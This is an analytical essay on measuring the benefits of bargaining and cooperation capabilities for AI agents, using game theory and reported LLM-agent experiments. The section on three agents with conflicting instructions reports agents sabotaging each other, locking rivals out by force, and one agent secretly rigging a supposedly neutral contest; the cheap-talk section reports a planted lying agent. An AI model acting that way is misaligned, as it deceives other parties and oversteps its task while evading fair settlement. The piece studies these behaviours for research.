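In the $100 game, the surplus is $40 whether the responder is weak or strong. The low offer leads to a fight 20% of the time, so the players lose 20% of the surplus on average.

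The share of surplus lost can differ from the share of negotiations that fail. If nine deals are worth $1 each and a tenth is worth $91, missing only the tenth is a 10% failure rate but loses 91% of the surplus. Agents can also lose surplus even when they always reach a deal. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents swapped goods that they valued differently. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents who knew only which good the other preferred exchanged two units of each, which produced the largest possible total gain. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one and did better than in the even swap, but the total gain was only 75% of the maximum.

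This measure is appealing because we don't have to sort agents into cooperators and exploiters, or decide whether a bluff is exploitative. It also requires little comparison between the parties' gains. If failures fall from 40% to 10% and the terms of the deal stay the same, each side's expected gain rises by half, whatever units we use. When agents trade several goods, as in the swap, we need a common unit to add up the gains. Unlike relative gain, the measure doesn't improve just because a tool has hurt exploiters more than cooperators.

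Agents still have to know what the parties want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, agents traded books for employees after a short chat about each person's taste. When an agent had to guess which of two books its person would prefer, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their participants, not because they traded badly. Calculating the loss from the agents' guesses about those preferences would miss most of it.

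### More agreements on worse terms

The main weakness of treating fewer failed bargains as the benefit is that a cooperator can still end up worse off. For example, a cooperator and an exploiter bargain over a surplus of 10. At first, they fail to agree 40% of the time and otherwise split it evenly. Then a new capability reduces failures to 10% but lets the exploiter take 8 of the 10. The cooperator's expected gain falls from 3 to 1.8.

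| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the surplus lost | 40% | 10% |
| Cooperator expects | 3 | 1.8 |
| Exploiter expects | 3 | 7.2 |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

The share lost has fallen by three quarters, but the cooperator's expected payoff has also fallen, by 40%. With failures at 10%, the cooperator needs at least a third of the surplus to be as well off as before. Even if the capability eliminated failure, the cooperator would still need 3 of the 10.

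One skill can easily have both effects. Suppose the proposer in the $100 game learns to tell weak responders from strong ones. It then offers $30 to the weak and $60 to the strong, and nobody fights. The proposer's average rises from $56 to $64, while each type of responder averages the same as before, so the proposer gets all the money saved by avoiding fights. Responders can also end up worse off. If the two types are equally common, a proposer who can't tell them apart does best to offer everyone $60. Once it can, weak responders lose $30 each, and the failure rate stays at zero.

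Sellers who can estimate what each customer would pay are in a similar position. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites Dubé and Misra's estimate, based on a field experiment, that personalized prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers got a lower price, and presumably some bought only because of it. But customers as a group gained 23% less.

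The clearest data on AI agents come from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Yale researchers. It covered 15,000 negotiations among five models. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Each side had a secret price limit, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree. For 400 of the products, some price fell within both limits.

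The table covers those 400 products and four of the five models. The last column multiplies the seller's average share of the surplus by the deal rate, so failed negotiations count as zero.

| Buyer's model | Deals reached | Buyer's share of the surplus in a deal | What the seller could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 62% |
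| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 65% |

The buyers that reached the most deals left sellers with the smallest share of the surplus. A seller who faced o3 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less likely to end up without a deal, but could expect 52% of the surplus instead of 65%.

o3 bargained hard and still had the highest deal rate in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made the largest concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it reached the fewest deals and got the smallest share of those it reached. Toughness could still lose deals, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded most slowly of the sellers and had the lowest deal rate among them, 91.7%.

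The study tested models from 2025. All had the same instruction to maximize their own gain, so the study, like Project Deal, compares bargaining skill rather than disposition. It does show that fewer failed bargains and worse terms for the other side can occur together in practice.

For the remaining 200 products, no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. Sellers facing o3 still accepted a loss-making price 5% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. With any other buyer, the average was 0.4% or less. Counting agreements would treat these sales as successes, and the share of surplus lost would not reflect them because there was no surplus to lose.

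Erdogan and colleagues found an even sharper trade-off when they changed what the agents knew. A buyer and a seller exchanged up to six messages about the price of one item. They knew either each other's exact price limits or only whether a profitable deal was possible. With exact limits, pairs of Grok 4.7 agents agreed every time, up from 80%. But whoever made the first offer took most of the surplus, and the average score for balance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one side takes everything, fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The average score without exact limits implies that the other agent got at least 27% of the surplus on average, even counting failed deals, compared with about 9% when the limits were known.

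Other models used the same information differently. GPT-6 Sol's results improved on Erdogan and colleagues' combined measure of agreement and balance, as did those of six of the other nine models. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact information caused more failures. Sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and Claude Opus 5.5 agents' gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

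### Threats that succeed without a fight

A threat that works also counts as a successful bargain on this measure. In Powell's model, suppose one state holds 20% of a territory worth 100 and its neighbour holds the rest. War would destroy a fifth of the value and give each an even chance of taking what remained. The first state expects 40 from war, more than the 20 it has, so its threat to fight is believable. The neighbour hands over land until the first state has 40, and keeps 60 instead of the 40 it would expect from war. Because they don't fight, the two states keep the surplus of 20 that war would have destroyed.

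If the first state then acquires weapons that raise its chance of winning to 75%, it can demand 60. The neighbour gives in again and keeps 40. The share lost is zero before and after, although the new weapons leave the neighbour with 20 less.

Better threats can even reduce the share lost to failed bargains. Suppose one robbery victim in five fights back because the gun might be fake, and both people get hurt. If robbers could prove their guns were real, every victim would pay and no bargains would fail. More people might then take up robbery, and each new robbery would count as another successful bargain in the average. As with the protection racket, we would be measuring from a disagreement point that the threat has already lowered.

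There is a case for counting bargains made under threat as successes. Once someone has pointed a gun at you, handing over your wallet is better than being shot, so a capability that prevents the shooting does some good. But this argument assumes that the capability doesn't make threats more common or demands larger. If it does, we need to compare outcomes with the no-interaction baseline instead.

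### Three agents with conflicting instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which agents had to settle a conflict that nobody had told them about. Three copies of one model each received an instruction to rewrite the same piece of software, but each had to use a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model, with four possible outcomes:

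- Force, when one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity, when all but one gave up.
- Truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging each other's work and protecting their own. The truces came when agents realized that the others just had different instructions. Many then apologized, undid the damage and asked for a human to decide.

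This resembles Fearon's problem of private information, but these agents probably had little to gain from hiding their instructions. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do.

Agents that were better at carrying out a task weren't consistently more willing to settle. The Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and Anthropic warns that more capable agents can take forceful action more quickly. Mythos 5's 98% truce rate therefore includes some runs in which one agent had already won by force and then reversed it. A measure of lost surplus should include the time and work the agents spent on the fight, which a count of final outcomes leaves out. When agents are passive, there may be little fighting, but the agent that refuses to give up gets everything it wanted.

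The software could end up in only one language, so the agents couldn't settle on something in between. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest, similar to Powell's coin toss, to see which version performed best. But the agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would favor Rust while seeming neutral to the others. The other two agents agreed to the contest, lost, and gave up on their own users' instructions, so all three reached a peaceful agreement, but one that the Rust agent had biased in its favor.

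### Adding a floor or a fairness condition

An obvious reply is to keep the measure and add protection for the weaker party. We could set a floor for each side by also requiring a Pareto improvement in expected payoffs. In the example with a surplus of 10, the cooperator falls from 3 to 1.8, so the capability fails. (A floor at the disagreement point would be too low, since the cooperator gets something from every deal.)

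But a floor for everyone also protects exploiters. The skill of checking claims would fail the test, because the exploiter loses a point when both sides have it. Protecting only cooperators would require sorting the agents, which this measure was supposed to avoid. Protecting whichever party is weaker doesn't solve this, because a small-time swindler may be weaker than the honest company they cheat.

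Another option is to score fairness and agreement together. Erdogan and colleagues multiply the two sides' gains, which gives an even split the highest score, and count a failed negotiation as zero. Multiplying has the advantage that changing one side's units never changes which outcome ranks higher. But we can do it in two ways, and they give opposite answers in our example:

| | Before | After |
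|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gains in each negotiation, then average | 15 | 14.4 |
| Average each side's gains, then multiply | 9 | 12.96 |

Erdogan and colleagues use the first method, under which the capability narrowly fails. If failures had fallen to 5% instead of 10%, the score would have risen to 15.2, and the capability would have passed even though the cooperator would expect only 1.9. So a high enough deal rate can make up for an unfair split under either method.

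A stricter rule would guarantee each side a minimum share of every deal. If the cooperator always got at least 4 of the 10, it would expect at least 3.6 after the change. But agents may disagree about how large the surplus is. Xie shows that two agents can follow the same rule of splitting the surplus equally and still fail to trade. Suppose an item costs a seller 50. The seller's agent thinks the item is worth 100 to the buyer and therefore considers 75 fair. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth 70 and considers 60 fair. If each insists on its fair price, they make no deal, although a price of 65 would benefit both sides even on the buyer's lower estimate.

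Verification helps only if it addresses what the agents disagree about. In Xie's model, the seller's agent can justify a high price by proving that it had evidence of a high value. Proving that it followed a restrained pricing rule addresses a different concern, that it was overcharging against its instructions.

The floor is therefore more useful for evaluating a capability than as a rule for agents to follow. In an experiment, researchers set each side's true values, so they can report both the share of the surplus lost and what each side expected with and without the capability. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. In a real market, researchers would have to estimate those values, and the parties might have reason to misreport them.

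## Four capabilities judged under every reading

One game of chicken is enough to compare the readings. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep going straight). The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to dare if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will dare. In the symmetric equilibrium, each dares half the time. Swerving then earns 3 or 1 with equal chance and daring earns 4 or 0, so both average 2 and neither driver has a reason to change. They crash one time in four. Suppose that a cooperator and an exploiter both play this way until one of these capabilities arrives:

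- Messages: The drivers can talk beforehand, and either can ignore what it hears. They agree to flip a coin to decide who dares and who swerves, so each averages 2.5. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because a driver who dares out of turn crashes.
- A commitment to dare: A driver visibly throws away the steering wheel. The other driver's best reply is to swerve, so they get 4 and 1. If both do it, both get 0.
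- A conditional commitment: A driver's car will swerve if the other car does and otherwise go straight. The other driver then has to choose between 3 and 0, and swerves, so each gets 3.
- A contract: Both cars swerve if both drivers sign, and each driver gets 3.

The next table shows the payoffs depending on who uses each capability, with the cooperator's first. Messages and contracts need both drivers, so they change nothing if only one has them.

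| Capability | Only the cooperator | Only the exploiter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Commitment to dare | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Conditional commitment | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Contract | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The verdicts follow from these payoffs. The baseline is the game without the capability, except in the catch-up rows. There, the exploiter already uses the capability in the baseline, and the cooperator then starts using it too. For the act reading, cooperating means swerving or keeping to an agreement, and exploiting means any daring that isn't part of an agreement. Both acts initially earn 2, so the advantage of cooperating starts at 0.

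| Measure | Who uses it | Messages | Commitment to dare | Conditional commitment | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: cooperator's absolute gain | Only the cooperator | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| | Only the exploiter | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| | Both | +0.5 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| | Cooperator catches up | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Agents: cooperator's relative gain | Only the cooperator | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
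| | Only the exploiter | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cooperator catches up | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts: advantage of cooperating | One driver | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| | The partner too | +0.5 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Chance of a crash (percentage points) | One driver | 0 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| | Both | −25 | +75 | −25 | −25 |

### Why the verdicts reverse

The commitment to dare gives the cooperator anything from +2 to −2, depending on who uses it. The −2 applies only if both drivers always use it, which sensible drivers wouldn't do. If both can commit and must decide simultaneously, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits two thirds of the time. They average 1.33 each and crash 47% of the time. The option of committing therefore lowers each driver's average payoff by 0.67, even though either would like to be the only one who had it.

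When the cooperator catches up, it causes a crash that lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0 and the exploiter's from 4 to 0. The cooperator loses 1 in absolute terms but gains 3 relative to the exploiter.

The commitment to dare is also the only capability that ever gives the cooperator a relative gain. The other three help both drivers equally when they help. A funder who required relative gain would therefore reject every capability that helps both drivers and might fund the one that works by threatening a crash.

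On the act reading, the same commitment goes from −2 to +1 once the partner has used it. Swerving is then better than daring, but only because giving in is the driver's best option. The verdict on messages depends on how we label the moves. The driver who wins the coin flip dares and gets 4, while the loser swerves and gets 1. If we counted every dare as exploitation, messages would favor exploitation by 3 points, although the drivers are only taking turns. The verdict on the conditional commitment also depends on labels, since the commitment includes a threat to crash.

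Counting crashes gives the most misleading result. When only the exploiter commits to daring, crashes disappear and the total payoff rises from 4 to 5, but the cooperator's payoff falls by half.

How we measure benefit matters more in chicken than in most games. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, 379 of them games of chicken, and compared three measures of welfare: the total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off player, and the product of the players' gains over their worst outcomes. All three gave the same best outcomes in every scenario outside chicken. In chicken, the total was often as high when one player gave way as when both did, and only the other two measures were higher when both gave way.

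### Which readings imply others

Some readings do imply others. Let c be the cooperator's gain over the baseline and e the exploiter's, both in the same unit.

In a constant-sum game, the total payoff never changes, so c + e = 0. The cooperator's relative gain is then c − e = 2c, which has the same sign as its absolute gain c, so the same player benefits by either measure.

If the total can change, a relative gain for the cooperator doesn't by itself guarantee an absolute gain, but it does if the total also rises. In that case c + e and c − e are both positive, so their sum, 2c, is positive, and the cooperator has gained. A funder who has shown that a tool raises total welfare and gives cooperators a relative gain therefore doesn't need to check separately that cooperators are better off.

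The converse is false because the contract gives both drivers an absolute gain of 1 and neither a relative gain. The proof also requires the total to include only cooperators and exploiters. If the cooperator loses 1, the exploiter loses 2 and a bystander gains 5, the total rises and the cooperator gains relative to the exploiter, but the cooperator is still worse off.

A capability can reduce failed bargains without helping the cooperator in either absolute or relative terms. The exploiter's commitment to dare, for example, prevents crashes but leaves the cooperator worse off on both measures. Helping the cooperator can also make failures more common. If a new device stops the exploiter from committing, the drivers go back to 2 each. The cooperator gains 1 in absolute terms and 3 in relative terms, but the chance of a crash rises from zero to 25%.

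### Messages a listener can ignore

Theory partly supports Dafoe and colleagues' conjecture that cheap talk tends to favor cooperation because listeners can ignore it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that cheap talk always allows a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. Adding a communication channel to the game of chicken therefore never removes the original equilibrium with a payoff of 2 each.

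But a listener can't bring about that equilibrium alone. Suppose only the exploiter can speak, and it announces that it will dare. If the cooperator believes this, it swerves and gets 1, and the exploiter does best by daring as announced. If the cooperator ignores the message and keeps daring half the time, it averages only 0.5 against an exploiter that dares. Ignoring the channel protects the cooperator only if the exploiter knows that the cooperator isn't listening.

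Language models can also be slow to stop trusting a bad channel. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four models play a stag hunt for five rounds. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, but a player who hunts the stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts hares. A player who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the others do. Before each round, every player broadcasts one word.

With no liar in the group, the models averaged 8.0 a round. El Mir and colleagues then made one player always broadcast "stag" but hunt hares. The other three averaged 1.5, half of what they would have earned by ignoring the messages and hunting hares. Their written reasoning shows they noticed the betrayal by the next round. The share hunting the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, but was still 38% in the last. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good and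 averaged 2.42, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying and averaged 0.45.

The liar earned 3 a round, which was a relative gain because its victims earned half as much, but an absolute loss because players in honest groups averaged 8.0.

These numbers still give the conjecture some support. In an earlier experiment that El Mir and colleagues built on, adding the channel raised the group's cooperation rate from 0% to 96.7%. Assuming players without a channel would all hunt hares and get 3, the channel is worth having unless more than about 77% of groups contain a liar.

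Cooperation also depends on what agents know about the channel. In one version without a liar, each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit, and in every round when it mentioned neither the limit nor the number of players.

Cheap talk works well in a stag hunt, because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag wants to join them. In chicken, a player who expects the other to swerve wants to go straight. When Cobben and colleagues added messages to their chicken scenarios, crashes rose from 6% to 26%, because models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve. Messages can help in chicken if they settle whose turn it is to swerve, but a simple promise to cooperate can backfire.

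A trusted mediator can do better than a public coin flip. Suppose it picks at random among three outcomes, in which both drivers swerve, only Row dares, or only Column dares, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, and so expects 2 from either move. Neither driver gains by ignoring the advice, and each averages 2.67 if both follow it. Across all the games Cobben and colleagues tested, mediation raised the share of welfare-maximizing choices by 31 percentage points, more than any of the other four mechanisms.

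### Contracts and one-sided commitments

Dafoe and colleagues also suggested that multilateral commitments, which require everyone's consent, favor cooperation more than unilateral ones do. Consent is a safeguard because a driver who expects a payoff of 2 without a contract won't sign unless it expects at least 2 with it.

The safeguard protects a driver only to the extent that the driver would do well without the contract, and a threat can make that outcome worse. Suppose the exploiter commits to dare unless the cooperator signs a contract under which both swerve and the cooperator pays the exploiter 1.5. The cooperator gets 1.5 by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs, and the exploiter gets 4.5. Given the threat, the contract makes both better off. But the cooperator is worse off than before the threat, and the possibility of such a contract makes threats more profitable, since the exploiter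 would otherwise get only 4.

Contracts can also fail because nobody signs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) points out that if both drivers expect to dare while the other swerves, neither will think an agreement to swerve is an improvement. A driver might also pretend to expect this to get better terms. *CoopEval*, which tested contracts on language models, also proves that if some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, contracts make that outcome reachable in equilibrium. The proof doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and in the paper's dilemmas it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

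*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* proposes agreements that don't require the drivers to agree about who would have won. They replace the game with one that has the same strategic structure but a better result for both players in every outcome. Preserving the structure is important. If the drivers just fitted airbags, so that a crash gave each 0.5 instead of 0, daring would be less dangerous. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each would dare two thirds of the time and average 1.67, less than the original 2. If they instead added 0.5 to every outcome, they would have no reason to drive differently, and each would get 0.5 more whatever happened.

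In chicken, Cobben and colleagues' contracts raised crashes from 6% to 38%, an even worse result than their messages produced. But the models were again reacting to learning that the other side would swerve. A contract that took effect only when both sides signed, and that actually controlled both cars, would prevent that response, so this is weak evidence against the conjecture. It is better evidence that agents need to understand that a contract binds them too.

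The other half of the conjecture, that unilateral commitments lean less towards cooperation, is harder to defend as a general rule. The conditional commitment in chicken is unilateral, yet it gives each driver 3. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work showing that even unconditional commitments can lead to better equilibria if ruling out one's own threats encourages others to cooperate. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players take turns making small binding promises to pay each other. The paper proves that they can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. In chicken, that means any split of 6 in which each driver gets more than 2.

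The order and size of the promises matter. *CoopEval* cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives an example in which total welfare is 6 without commitments and lower when both players can commit at the same time. Each threatens to destroy some of its own payoff to influence the other. This example doesn't refute the conjecture about contracts, because neither player needs the other's consent to commit.

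Unilateral and multilateral commitments can also be hard to tell apart. Dafoe and colleagues mention a plan for US states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same. Each state commits on its own, but together the promises work like a contract.

A more useful test may be whether the other side can refuse without ending up worse off. A driver can refuse a contract and still expect 2, unless someone has made a threat first. Throwing away the steering wheel leaves the other driver with at most 1. This test isn't perfect, because the conditional commitment also makes refusal worse and still benefits both drivers.

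Dafoe and colleagues think unconditional one-sided commitments may be the easiest to make, since an agent only needs a way to limit its own options. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that people will have incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments. If both are right, the ability to make one-sided commitments may be developed without charitable funding, and a funder could do more good by supporting the harder conditional and multilateral kinds.

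### From one game to many

A capability will be used in many games besides chicken. For example, the ability to make unconditional commitments of any kind changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, it lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 if only the exploiter uses it. It can help both players in a two-player stag hunt where each gets 3 for hunting the stag together, 1 for hunting a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. If mistrust would otherwise lead both to hunt hares, either can commit to the stag and raise both payoffs from 1 to 3.

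The cooperator's gains in the three games are 0, −1 and +2. If we count games, the result is a tie, with one gain and one loss. If we average the gains, the capability passes with +0.33. If we require that the capability never harms the cooperator, it fails.

The average depends on how common each game is. Here it stays positive as long as games of chicken are less than twice as common as stag hunts. Cobben and colleagues' scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts, and with those weights the average is +0.22. But a language model generated the scenarios from a list of risks, so we can't infer from these counts how often agents will face each game.

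The mix of partners matters as well. A contest at NeurIPS 2024 varied both. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe how 25 teams each submitted an agent to play in text-based social situations. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so the teams could only change the code around it. There were five kinds of situation:

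- Friends choose a pub.
- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent and the rest were the organizers' characters. In "visitor" scenarios, it was the other way round. A resident has to keep cooperation going when a few others might undermine it, while a visitor has to notice how the majority behaves and fit in. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested the agents on new ones, some of which included uncooperative partners.

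To compare scores across scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled them so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best. The average agent scored 0.426. Agents scored lower in scenarios the organizers had marked as requiring skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

They ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess, but also tried several voting rules that treat each scenario as a voter. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked pairs starts from the most decisive head-to-head results. The top five agents by Elo then played each other in a final, along with a standard "rational agent" for comparison.

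| Agent | Elo rank | Copeland rank | Ranked-pairs rank | Elo rank in the final (of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Megamind came first on the new scenarios but last in the final. Cgcal won the final after placing anywhere from second to eighth, depending on the rule. In the final, the voting rules all put Cgcal first and Megamind fourth. So changing the partners changed the ranking more than changing the rule did, at least for the leader. Megamind's designers built it to choose the personality that would best counter its opponents. That may have worked less well against other strong agents, but one result isn't enough to establish this.

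The contest used a single small model from 2024, only 14 held-out scenarios and text-only communication, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents. Its design is still useful for our question, with two changes. Because we want to judge capabilities rather than rank agents, we would run the same agents through every scenario with and without the capability. We would also record their partners' results. The contest scored agents only on their own results because the organizers had designed the scenarios so that an agent would mostly do well by finding mutual gains. But one team entered an agent designed to manipulate its opponents' reasoning, and if an agent like that scored well, we couldn't tell from its own score who had lost as a result.

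Rescaling scores also affects the weights. In our game of chicken, payoffs run from 0 to 4, so a gain of 1 counts as 0.25. If a crash were worth −96 instead of 0, the range would be 100 and the same gain would count as 0.01. A game with a terrible worst case would hardly affect the average unless that outcome occurred. Voting rules avoid this problem because they use only the order of the results, but they treat a tiny gain and a huge one alike.

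Averaging over partners also requires choosing how much weight to give each one. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game with contracts, one Qwen model ranked second when all models were equally common, but second to last after users had switched to the more successful models.

### Every reading, or the one that fits the decision

A funder could therefore support only capabilities that succeed under every reading, so that nobody could defend a harmful tool by picking a favorable one. Clifton and Martin's preference for skills that "robustly" improve social welfare is similar.

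None of the four capabilities in chicken passes such a test, because the three that help both drivers never give the cooperator a relative gain. A weaker test would require only that a capability do no harm under any reading. Messages, the conditional commitment and the contract pass this weaker test, and the commitment to dare fails it, which seems right.

But the weaker test also fails when we vary the partners. One liar in the stag hunt left the honest players with 1.5 instead of 3. The conditional commitment hurts the cooperator if the exploiter has already thrown away the steering wheel, because the cooperator then crashes and gets 0 instead of swerving and getting 1. A test that covers every possible population would reject nearly every capability, including those that do a great deal of good in most populations.

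Alternatively, we can choose the reading that suits the decision, as we did for the different baselines and for absolute and relative gain. For a free message protocol, the relevant number is usually the cooperator's absolute gain when everyone has the protocol. If one group in five contains a liar, El Mir and colleagues' figures imply that honest players average 6.7, compared with 3 without the channel, so the protocol looks well worth publishing. The Cooperative AI Foundation allows for both general and specific claims, inviting research on whether capabilities are net-positive "overall, in general, or in specific settings".

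This flexibility makes it easy to choose a flattering reading. A company selling commitments to dare could truthfully advertise that its first customer eliminated crashes and raised the total payoff. Funders can guard against this by asking applicants to name the agents, the baseline, the measure and the weights before they see any results. The contest's organizers took a similar precaution by recording which skills each scenario required before any team submitted an agent.
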